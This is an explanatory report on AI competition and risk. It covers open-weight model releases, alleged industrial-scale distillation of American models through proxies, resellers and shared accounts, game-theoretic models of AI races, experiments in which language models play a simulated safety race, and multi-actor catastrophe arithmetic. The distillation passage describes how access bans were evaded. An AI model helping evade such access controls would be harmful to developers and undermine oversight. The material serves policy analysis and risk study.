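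Several of their predecessors would have fallen below compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released between December 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about half the level at which the European Union's extra rules begin.

The leading American open model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026. It scores 323 on Raschka's index, which puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google also publish open models, such as gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4, but keep their strongest models closed.

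### Do American open models only replace Chinese ones?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models so that developers around the world would build on them. Supporters can argue that this adds no danger because anyone who wants an open model can already download a Chinese one, so an American release changes whose model people use without giving more people access to one.

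The scores mostly support this argument so far. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, while an Alibaba model released 11 days earlier scored 145.8. Ergo came out 27 days after the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither American release raised the highest general capability available for download, although a model with a lower overall score could still be better in one dangerous field.

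Ergo scores higher than Kimi K3 and needs less hardware. It has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights fit on 14 H100s, while K3's need 35. An organization that could afford to run Ergo but not K3 has therefore gained capability, unless one of the smaller Chinese models is just as good.

American releases can also help Chinese developers. US security agencies list OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b among the models whose answers Moonshot used for training.

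The argument gets weaker if American open models succeed. To win over developers who now choose Kimi or Qwen, an American company could offer a model that is better, cheaper to run or more trusted. A better model would raise the level of capability that anyone can download, and a cheaper one would be usable by actors with less hardware. A more trusted model would add little danger, because it would mainly attract banks and ministries that refuse Chinese software, and these are not the actors most likely to cause harm.

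It also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. Alibaba already sells access to some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, without releasing the weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, or if a chip shortage slowed them down, the best American open model would soon be the strongest model anyone could download. An American company that released weights then would increase the number of capable actors, and it could not undo the release. The White House's voluntary review of new models for hacking risk would help little because it reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

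### Distillation through ordinary customer accounts

Because distillation needs only a model's answers, selling access around the world leaks some capability even when the weights never leave the developer's servers.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

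According to the agencies, the companies gained access through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that strip out information about the customer. They also used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on users in China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of engineers. When one route closed, software switched to another. An adoption-first strategy adds more such routes, because a developer has to know its customers at every new cloud partner and reseller.

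The volumes are also small enough to hide. Figures from Cloutier and colleagues imply that OpenAI's interface handled about 20 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Ten billion tokens would be a two-thousandth of one day's traffic and would cost $80,000 at GPT-4.1's price. The agencies advise developers to look for accounts that run at full capacity from their first day, to share their findings with each other, and to alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect distillation.

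Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. The agencies accept that it is legitimate and useful in research, but they object to the scale, the false identities and the breach of the developers' terms of use.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

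Some details in the advisory don't fit this strong claim well. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so these three models could have helped train later versions of V3 but not R1, the release that first alarmed American investors.

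Timing also limits what Moonshot could have learned from Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say supplied significant data for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would have been through most of its first stage of training by the time Fable 5 came out, so Fable's answers probably contributed only to the last stages. Late training can improve a model a lot, but it builds on earlier training that Moonshot had to do with its own chips.

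Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thinks the focus on distillation misses a more important source of progress. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he points to training environments, the simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks and gets feedback. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new ones, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He thinks Chinese companies keep up on coding because good environments for it are already on sale, and that they will find it harder to keep up in fields such as law or accounting, where the data are private.

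The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusations that Moonshot trained it on answers from American models. American companies block many hacking requests, so a rival that trained on their models' answers would collect few good examples. But a company that had concentrated on popular coding tests would produce a model with the same weakness, so the weakness does not settle whether the accusations are true.

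scaling01 looked for the start of large-scale distillation in the speed of progress and found that Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. scaling01 does not think much of this method, and lists other possible causes. Following is easier than leading, developers can train for public tests, and the comparison picked out the two Chinese companies that had improved most. The evidence supports the view that distillation saved Chinese developers time and money, but nobody outside them can say how much.

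The six companies already had chips and skilled teams, so distillation has mostly strengthened existing developers and has not created new ones. It still adds capable actors when the resulting models are released openly. When Moonshot trains K3 partly on Claude's answers and then publishes the weights, some of the capability Anthropic sold as a monitored service becomes available to every firm or group that can rent a few dozen chips. An exporter that sells only access and counts only its own customers would miss these actors.

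## What do racing models predict when more actors compete?

Most formal models of AI races predict that developers take less care as the number of close competitors grows. The models give much less reason to expect this effect from a competitor far behind. Most buyers of exported chips start far behind, which matters for the informal argument that exports would draw new developers into the race and leave less room for safety work.

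The models are simplified games, and their percentages follow from assumptions rather than data. They are most useful for working out when an extra competitor should matter.

### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later papers start from. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

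A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten points, and a team that drops every precaution gains only one point. If μ is 1, a weak team can make up almost any gap by dropping precautions.

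Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's.

### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

Suppose every team knows every capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

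s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, or 1 if its lead Δ is at least e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to shrink the lead. When n teams draw their capabilities at random, the probability that the lead is larger than some number d is (1 − d/μ)ⁿ. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible leads gives, when e is at most μ,

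expected risk of disaster = 1 − (μ / (e(n+1))) × [1 − (1 − e/μ)ⁿ⁺¹]

This rearranges the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*. When e is larger than μ, no lead is big enough for complete safety, and the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n+1)).

If μ and e are both 1, the expression in square brackets equals 1 and the risk is n/(n+1). That is 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten. A third team adds about 8 percentage points, while an eleventh adds less than one.

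### When extra teams do not raise the risk

The result changes if teams know less or if capability matters more. The table compares the setting above with one in which μ is 10 and e is 0.5, so recklessness gives a team little advantage and losing harms it less.

| Setting | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 90% |
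| μ = 1, e = 1 | Only their own | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| μ = 10, e = 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 10, e = 0.5 | Only their own | 0.75% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| μ = 10, e = 0.5 | Everybody's | 5% | 12% | 22% |

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the team gains εes/μ. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). Teams choose complete safety as long as μ is at least en, so in the second setting the risk stays at zero until there are more than 20 teams. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams always increase the danger in this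 case, but by their formula it rises only once n exceeds μ/e.

When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(e(n−1)+1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The strongest team always wins, and it is likely to be stronger when there are more teams. Adding teams therefore lowers the risk if μ is high, but raises it if μ is low, because then even a strong team is tempted to sacrifice safety.

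Every extra team raises the risk for all values of μ and e only when every team's capability is public. Today's AI companies are closest to this case because they publish test scores and outsiders rank them, although they also keep some models private.

Lower enmity reduces the risk for any number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule that the winner must give part of its gains to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every team considers the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 62.5 percent of its original value. With μ = e = 1 and public capabilities, the risk then drops from 67 to 49 percent for two teams and from 83 to 73 percent for five. The risk with five teams under this rule is still higher than with two teams without it.

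### More firms, or more resources for each

Later models drop some of the assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice* but mostly keep its prediction about numbers. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced the single choice with a population of teams that copy whichever strategy does best. An unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one (s is a speed here) and saves the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. If a large prize is close, the outcome for two teams depends on the probability of a setback, as follows when unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast:

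- below 33 percent, everyone gains from speed
- between 33 and 78 percent, all teams would be better off safe, but unsafe teams win and the others copy them
- above 78 percent, teams choose safety on their own

Han and colleagues found that the dangerous middle range widens as teams join, because a larger group is more likely to contain one unsafe team that wins the prize. Extending their two-team calculation to N teams raises the range's upper limit to 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)). At the same speed, the limit is 88 percent for three teams and 94 percent for five.

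Their result is different if the prize is far away, because teams then earn more from ordinary products along the way than from the final prize. Safe strategies win out even where faster development would benefit everyone. Extra teams widen the range of conditions in which private and public interests conflict, but the conflict is now that teams are too cautious. People who expect AI to progress gradually therefore have less reason to worry about extra competitors than people who expect a breakthrough soon.

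*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources, with each firm splitting its share between speed and safety. As the pool is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competition between two states is enough to force deployment at a loss.

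Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk when there are more. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda concludes that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

Under this model, two deals that export the same number of chips could have opposite effects. Chips for a data center that an existing American developer runs abroad give more resources to a firm already in the race, while chips sold to a new national developer may add a firm. Nobody has estimated the critical number for the real industry, so it is unclear whether extra compute for the five leading firms makes them safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can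 make the race safer by entering it, so a new national developer need not be harmful.

### How much the number of labs could matter

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of extra labs. Its model covers the period between an AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but the labs are competing for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier makes a lab more likely to win it.

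| Labs | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the trend with what he calls a lab's hurdle: how much a month of delay must reduce the total danger before the lab accepts it. For a racing lab the hurdle is

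Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of finishing a month earlier and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. It is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Under a common rule it is only 0.25 percent, because the prize goes to one of the labs at any speed.

The 75 percent risk for three labs is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability. The other rows follow from those choices. If the starting risk were 25 percent instead, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent, so racing would still account for most of the risk. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces a race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of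 5 to 10 percent, though mostly for a longer period and without assuming a race this fast.

The trend also depends on whether each new lab adds to the total danger. In the main version, the danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs share it, so each lab takes less account of the harm it might cause as more labs join. Gan also tried a version in which every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. In that version, competitive pressure on each lab peaks at three labs and then declines. The total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five labs, because more labs could cause the catastrophe.

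### Whether competitors can slow down together

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the most capable model is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

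The outcome depends on a measure of how dangerous racing is. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Above (1 − g)α, both firms keeping to the pace of safety research is an equilibrium, and both racing forever no longer is. Between these limits, either outcome can last. In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1.0 and the danger is 0.9. Relative to their starting profits, two level firms would each earn 0.40 by keeping to the pace of safety research and 0.34 by racing. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 by keeping to the pace of safety research until the rival catches up and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing throughout. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

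In this model, danger makes restraint easier, because firms that expect to lose everything in a disaster have a reason to avoid one together. A firm that is behind can also catch up without starting a race. In the cooperative equilibrium, it develops at full speed until it is level with the leader, while a leader that has gone as far as safety research allows advances only as fast as that research does. Both then keep to that pace. The arrangement is at risk if a newcomer enters and the others expect it to keep racing. The model has only two firms, so it does not show how much harder restraint becomes when each firm has several others to watch.

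Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that if one firm makes a believable promise to go slower, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the number of labs. When N labs are level and one slows down a little, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps if it loses. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than 3 times what a losing lab keeps when there are three labs, and more than 15 times when there are five.

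Even with only three labs, large cuts by one lab reduce the risk only modestly. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two lower the share of compute they devote to capability only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If two labs followed the rule and the third stayed at 50 percent, the risk under Gan's formula would be about 40 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three complied.

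This supports the view that a small group of developers in one country could slow down more easily than a larger group spread across several countries. No rule currently requires them to. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development.

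The models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy can ruin cooperation. In their model, a firm's new AI models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. When the danger is moderate, firms can keep to a safe pace only if that time is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, also examines the choice between safety and performance when rivals may be unsure of each other's strength.

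The difference comes from whether teams can respond to each other. In a race with a single choice, information about a rival can only change how much risk a team takes, while in a longer race it also lets a team check that its rival is still holding back. The longer race is closer to the situation of real developers, who make many decisions over several years. Developers that secretly train on smuggled chips would therefore be harder to include in an agreement than those that rent monitored chips.

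### Experiments with people and with language models

Direct evidence on behavior in AI races is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player in front won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback, which became more likely the more often that player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

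The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Both preregistered predictions failed. People facing a 90 percent maximum risk chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent, and participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The researchers found other patterns in exploratory analysis. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. After making an unsafe choice, players were slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. The experiment therefore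 better supports the idea that players copy a rival's risk-taking than the idea that falling behind causes it. Every race had two players, so the experiment could not test the effect of adding more.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as the players and added races of three to five. In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with people at 56 percent. The larger races used two OpenAI models:

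| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the race grew. The comparison does not isolate the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and instruction length. It also lacked a matching two-player race.

Some of the models probably did not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Instructions that gave a model a cautious or daring personality affected its play far more than its position did. Moving from the most cautious personality to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

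Falling behind may have affected GPT-5-nano's choices. Without a personality, it chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent of the time when it was last. With a daring personality, it did so 63 percent of the time when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. Unsafe moves also help a player get ahead, so reckless players tend to become leaders, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of position on choices.

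### When a distant follower changes the race

Exports mostly create followers who start far behind, and some of the models can help assess whether such followers matter. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects the leader's safety. The paper assumes that a new team is as likely to lead as any other, so one that joins five others has a one-in-three chance of landing in the top two. A new developer in a country that has never trained a strong model has a smaller chance.

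Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, the runner-up has 0.7 and e is 1, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent. A newcomer at 0.2 leaves the risk unchanged. A newcomer at 0.9 becomes the runner-up, cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90 percent. A newcomer at 1.5 takes the lead by 0.5 and lowers the risk to 50 percent. An export that moves the existing runner-up from 0.7 to 0.9 also raises the risk to 90 percent, without changing the number of teams.

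In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning declines gradually as it falls further behind. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5, so a follower that finishes two years later still has some chance. Gan's calibration sets the prize at three times what a lab keeps if it loses. Competition then makes each month saved worth 7.5% × 3p(1 − p)/(3p + 1) of the lab's expected payoff, where p is its chance of winning. The table applies this formula to labs that are level at the front, before and after one more competitor joins.

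| Labs level at the front | No newcomer | Newcomer two years behind | Newcomer one year behind | Newcomer level with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.77% | 1.48% | 2.25% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 2.34% | 2.43% | 2.50% |
| 3 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 2.48% | 2.41% |
| 5 | 2.25% | 2.22% | 2.18% | 2.08% |

Even a distant follower puts substantial pressure on a lab that would otherwise be alone. A newcomer two years behind creates about a third as much pressure as one that is level, and a newcomer one year behind creates about two-thirds as much. When three or five labs are already level, a newcomer at any distance adds no pressure. The calculation leaves out an effect in Gan's main version, where each lab considers a smaller share of the total danger. Including it would make extra labs somewhat more harmful. The calculation also leaves out any disaster the newcomer might cause on its own, whether or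 not it is racing.

If the race is between firms, the five at the frontier already put heavy pressure on each other, and a new developer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh that is two years behind should change their behavior very little. If the race is between countries, the United States is the only leader and China is its closest follower. With China six months behind, the same formula gives 1.89 percent a month, more than four-fifths of the pressure from a rival level with the leader. In that case, chips and distilled answers that help Chinese developers stay close would put more pressure on American safety work than a new national laboratory in the Gulf.

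In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety also depends on the runner-up's enmity, or how much it would mind losing. If the runner-up has an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. An adoption-first strategy might lower enmity by giving foreign partners a share in the success of American AI. This would help most with a close rival, but China is not a partner in the strategy.

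Uncertainty about rivals' capabilities can give a distant follower more influence. A leader that knows only its own capability treats every rival as possibly strong and chooses a safety level of x/(e(n−1)+1). With x = 2 and e = 1, it chooses complete safety against one rival, 0.67 against two and 0.5 against three, even if the third has no chance of winning. A government that sells 100,000 chips to a secretive buyer may therefore cause the leaders to cut safety more than the buyer's real abilities would justify. Public test results and inspections of data centers would reduce this effect, though they would also reveal which rivals are close.

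A distant follower can also suddenly become a close one by stealing weights or downloading an open model. The racing models leave out such jumps. A follower that has a large cluster of chips but lacks a good model could move up much faster this way than one that lacks both.

Wider sharing could weaken the race if it went far enough. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals also read what labs publish. Open models still come out months after the closed ones they match, and in Gan's model a six-month lead multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.6. At the present level of openness, developers therefore still have a strong reason to race.

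## How does risk grow when many actors can each cause a disaster alone?

When any one of many actors could cause a disaster alone, the total risk at first grows almost in proportion to their number, and it levels off only when it is already very high. In a race, rivals push each other to cut corners, but here a new actor adds risk even if the others don't react to it.

Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. One actor gets through the year without a disaster with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

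1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, which it could truthfully call small, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 0.5 percent with five actors, 4.9 percent with 50 and 39 percent with 500. Extra years have the same effect as extra actors, so 50 actors also reach 39 percent over ten years.

### Reckless actors, shared uncertainty and changing defenses

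The formula treats every actor as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that five of the 500 actors each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other 495 have none. The average is still 0.1 percent, and the total risk is about the same, at 41 percent. But stopping those five actors would remove the risk, while stopping any five of 500 equally dangerous actors would lower it only from 39.4 to 39.1 percent.

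The same applies to adding actors. A hundred new governments, each with a 0.001 percent chance of causing a disaster, would add about a tenth of a percentage point to a low total risk. One group with a 10 percent chance would add as much as roughly 10,000 such governments. An exporter therefore needs to know which actors its sales add, as well as how many.

Serious cyberattacks come largely from a few sources. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. It believed about 75 percent had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Horne named Russia, China and Iran. However, none of these incidents was a disaster, and a government that hacks to spy has little reason to cause mass deaths. States may therefore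 account for a smaller share of the catastrophic risk than of the incidents.

The formula also assumes that the actors' risks are independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new kind of model can guide a mass attack, in which case p is 0.2 percent for every actor, and a 50 percent chance that it cannot, in which case p is zero. The average is again 0.1 percent. Five actors still produce a risk of 0.5 percent, but 500 produce 32 percent instead of 39, and no number of actors could push the risk above 50 percent. Shared uncertainty therefore lowers the total risk much more for a large group than for a small one.

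The formula holds defenses fixed. If defenders halved p every year, the total risk over all years from 50 actors that each started at 0.1 percent would stay below 10 percent. But if the number of actors also doubled every year, the yearly risk would stay at 4.9 percent. Whether defenders can improve that fast depends partly on how much they gain from the same AI tools.

Nobody has measured p for a real technology, though some people have estimated the total risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Spread evenly, that chance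 is about 4.7 percent a year, which is equally close to the figures for 50 actors at 0.1 percent and five actors at 1 percent. The estimate also includes accidents and AI systems acting outside human control, and Saeri and colleagues describe it as a summary of belief, not a measured frequency. It therefore doesn't show whether many actors or a few are the greater concern.

### How well-meaning actors cause harm

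One person can cause a disaster without malice. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting, reportedly believing that a few could do little harm. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought rabbits to Australia but had not, and one person's misjudgment was enough to cause the damage.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each member of a group can take some action alone and all of them want only what is good for everyone, the member with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value decides for the whole group. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

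In their model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates this value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, one actor wrongly goes ahead with probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

and at least one of N does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the earlier formula, with honest error as the source of p.

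Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent. The table extends the calculation to acts that do more harm and to larger groups.

| True value of the act | 1 actor | 5 actors | 50 actors | 500 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
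| −1 | 16% | 58% | over 99% | over 99% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 68% | over 99% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7% | 49% |

Larger groups make more frequent and worse mistakes. An act with a value of −3 is about as likely in a group of 500 as an act with a value of −1 is in a group of four.

Publishing the weights of a powerful model closely fits this description, because any developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it. About fourteen firms are known to train strong models. If each had a model whose release would be harmful at the −1 level, the chance that at least one would publish it would be 91 percent, even if all fourteen cared only about the public good. Real developers also have commercial reasons to publish, which would raise the figure. But they read the same safety research and test their models in similar ways, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That would lower the figure, because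 their decisions would be less independent.

The curse also works in reverse when any member can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. A safety agreement that needs every AI developer's consent would become harder to reach with each new developer.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position hold back enough to cancel the curse. They could demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if possible acts are as likely to be good as bad, each of four actors should go ahead only when its estimate of the act's value is above about 1, not above zero. In the example with a true value of −1, this would cut the chance of a mistake from 50 to 9 percent. Actors could also vote. Five actors who followed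 a majority vote would approve the harmful act 3 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if each acted alone.

These methods could work for fourteen firms that know of each other, but they would be of little use to thousands of people fine-tuning downloaded models, who don't know how many others are making the same decision. They also fail if even one capable actor ignores the rule.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that many advances in history came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most others with access would probably have voted against the leak. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that independent action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer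 the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse happened to offset the discouragement.

The historical objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to every scientific paper or act of dissent. It has less force for irreversible releases that might help someone kill a great many people. Most of history's celebrated mavericks were not taking risks that large.

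### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers a harder case, in which some actors do want destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from everyday life. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and that physicists could not have known beforehand that a real bomb would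 be difficult to build.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as at least 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He thinks today's world is vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, countries cannot reliably cooperate on urgent problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

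The danger from a technology depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage one use does. Suppose five moderately skilled people could build a crude nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen able to kill billions in a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, the formula gives a 1 percent chance that a group of 10,000 specialists includes such a person, a 63 percent chance for a million users and near certainty for ten million. The chance that one of them causes a disaster is lower, because not everyone who wants destruction would succeed. But the figures show why giving the public access to an expert tool changes the danger it poses.

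Bostrom also argues that halving the number of destructive people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how much damage one person could do with a new weapon. He treats a million deaths, ten million, and so on up to everyone alive as about equally likely. That range spans about 3.9 orders of magnitude, and halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3, so it would prevent devastation in about 8 percent of cases.

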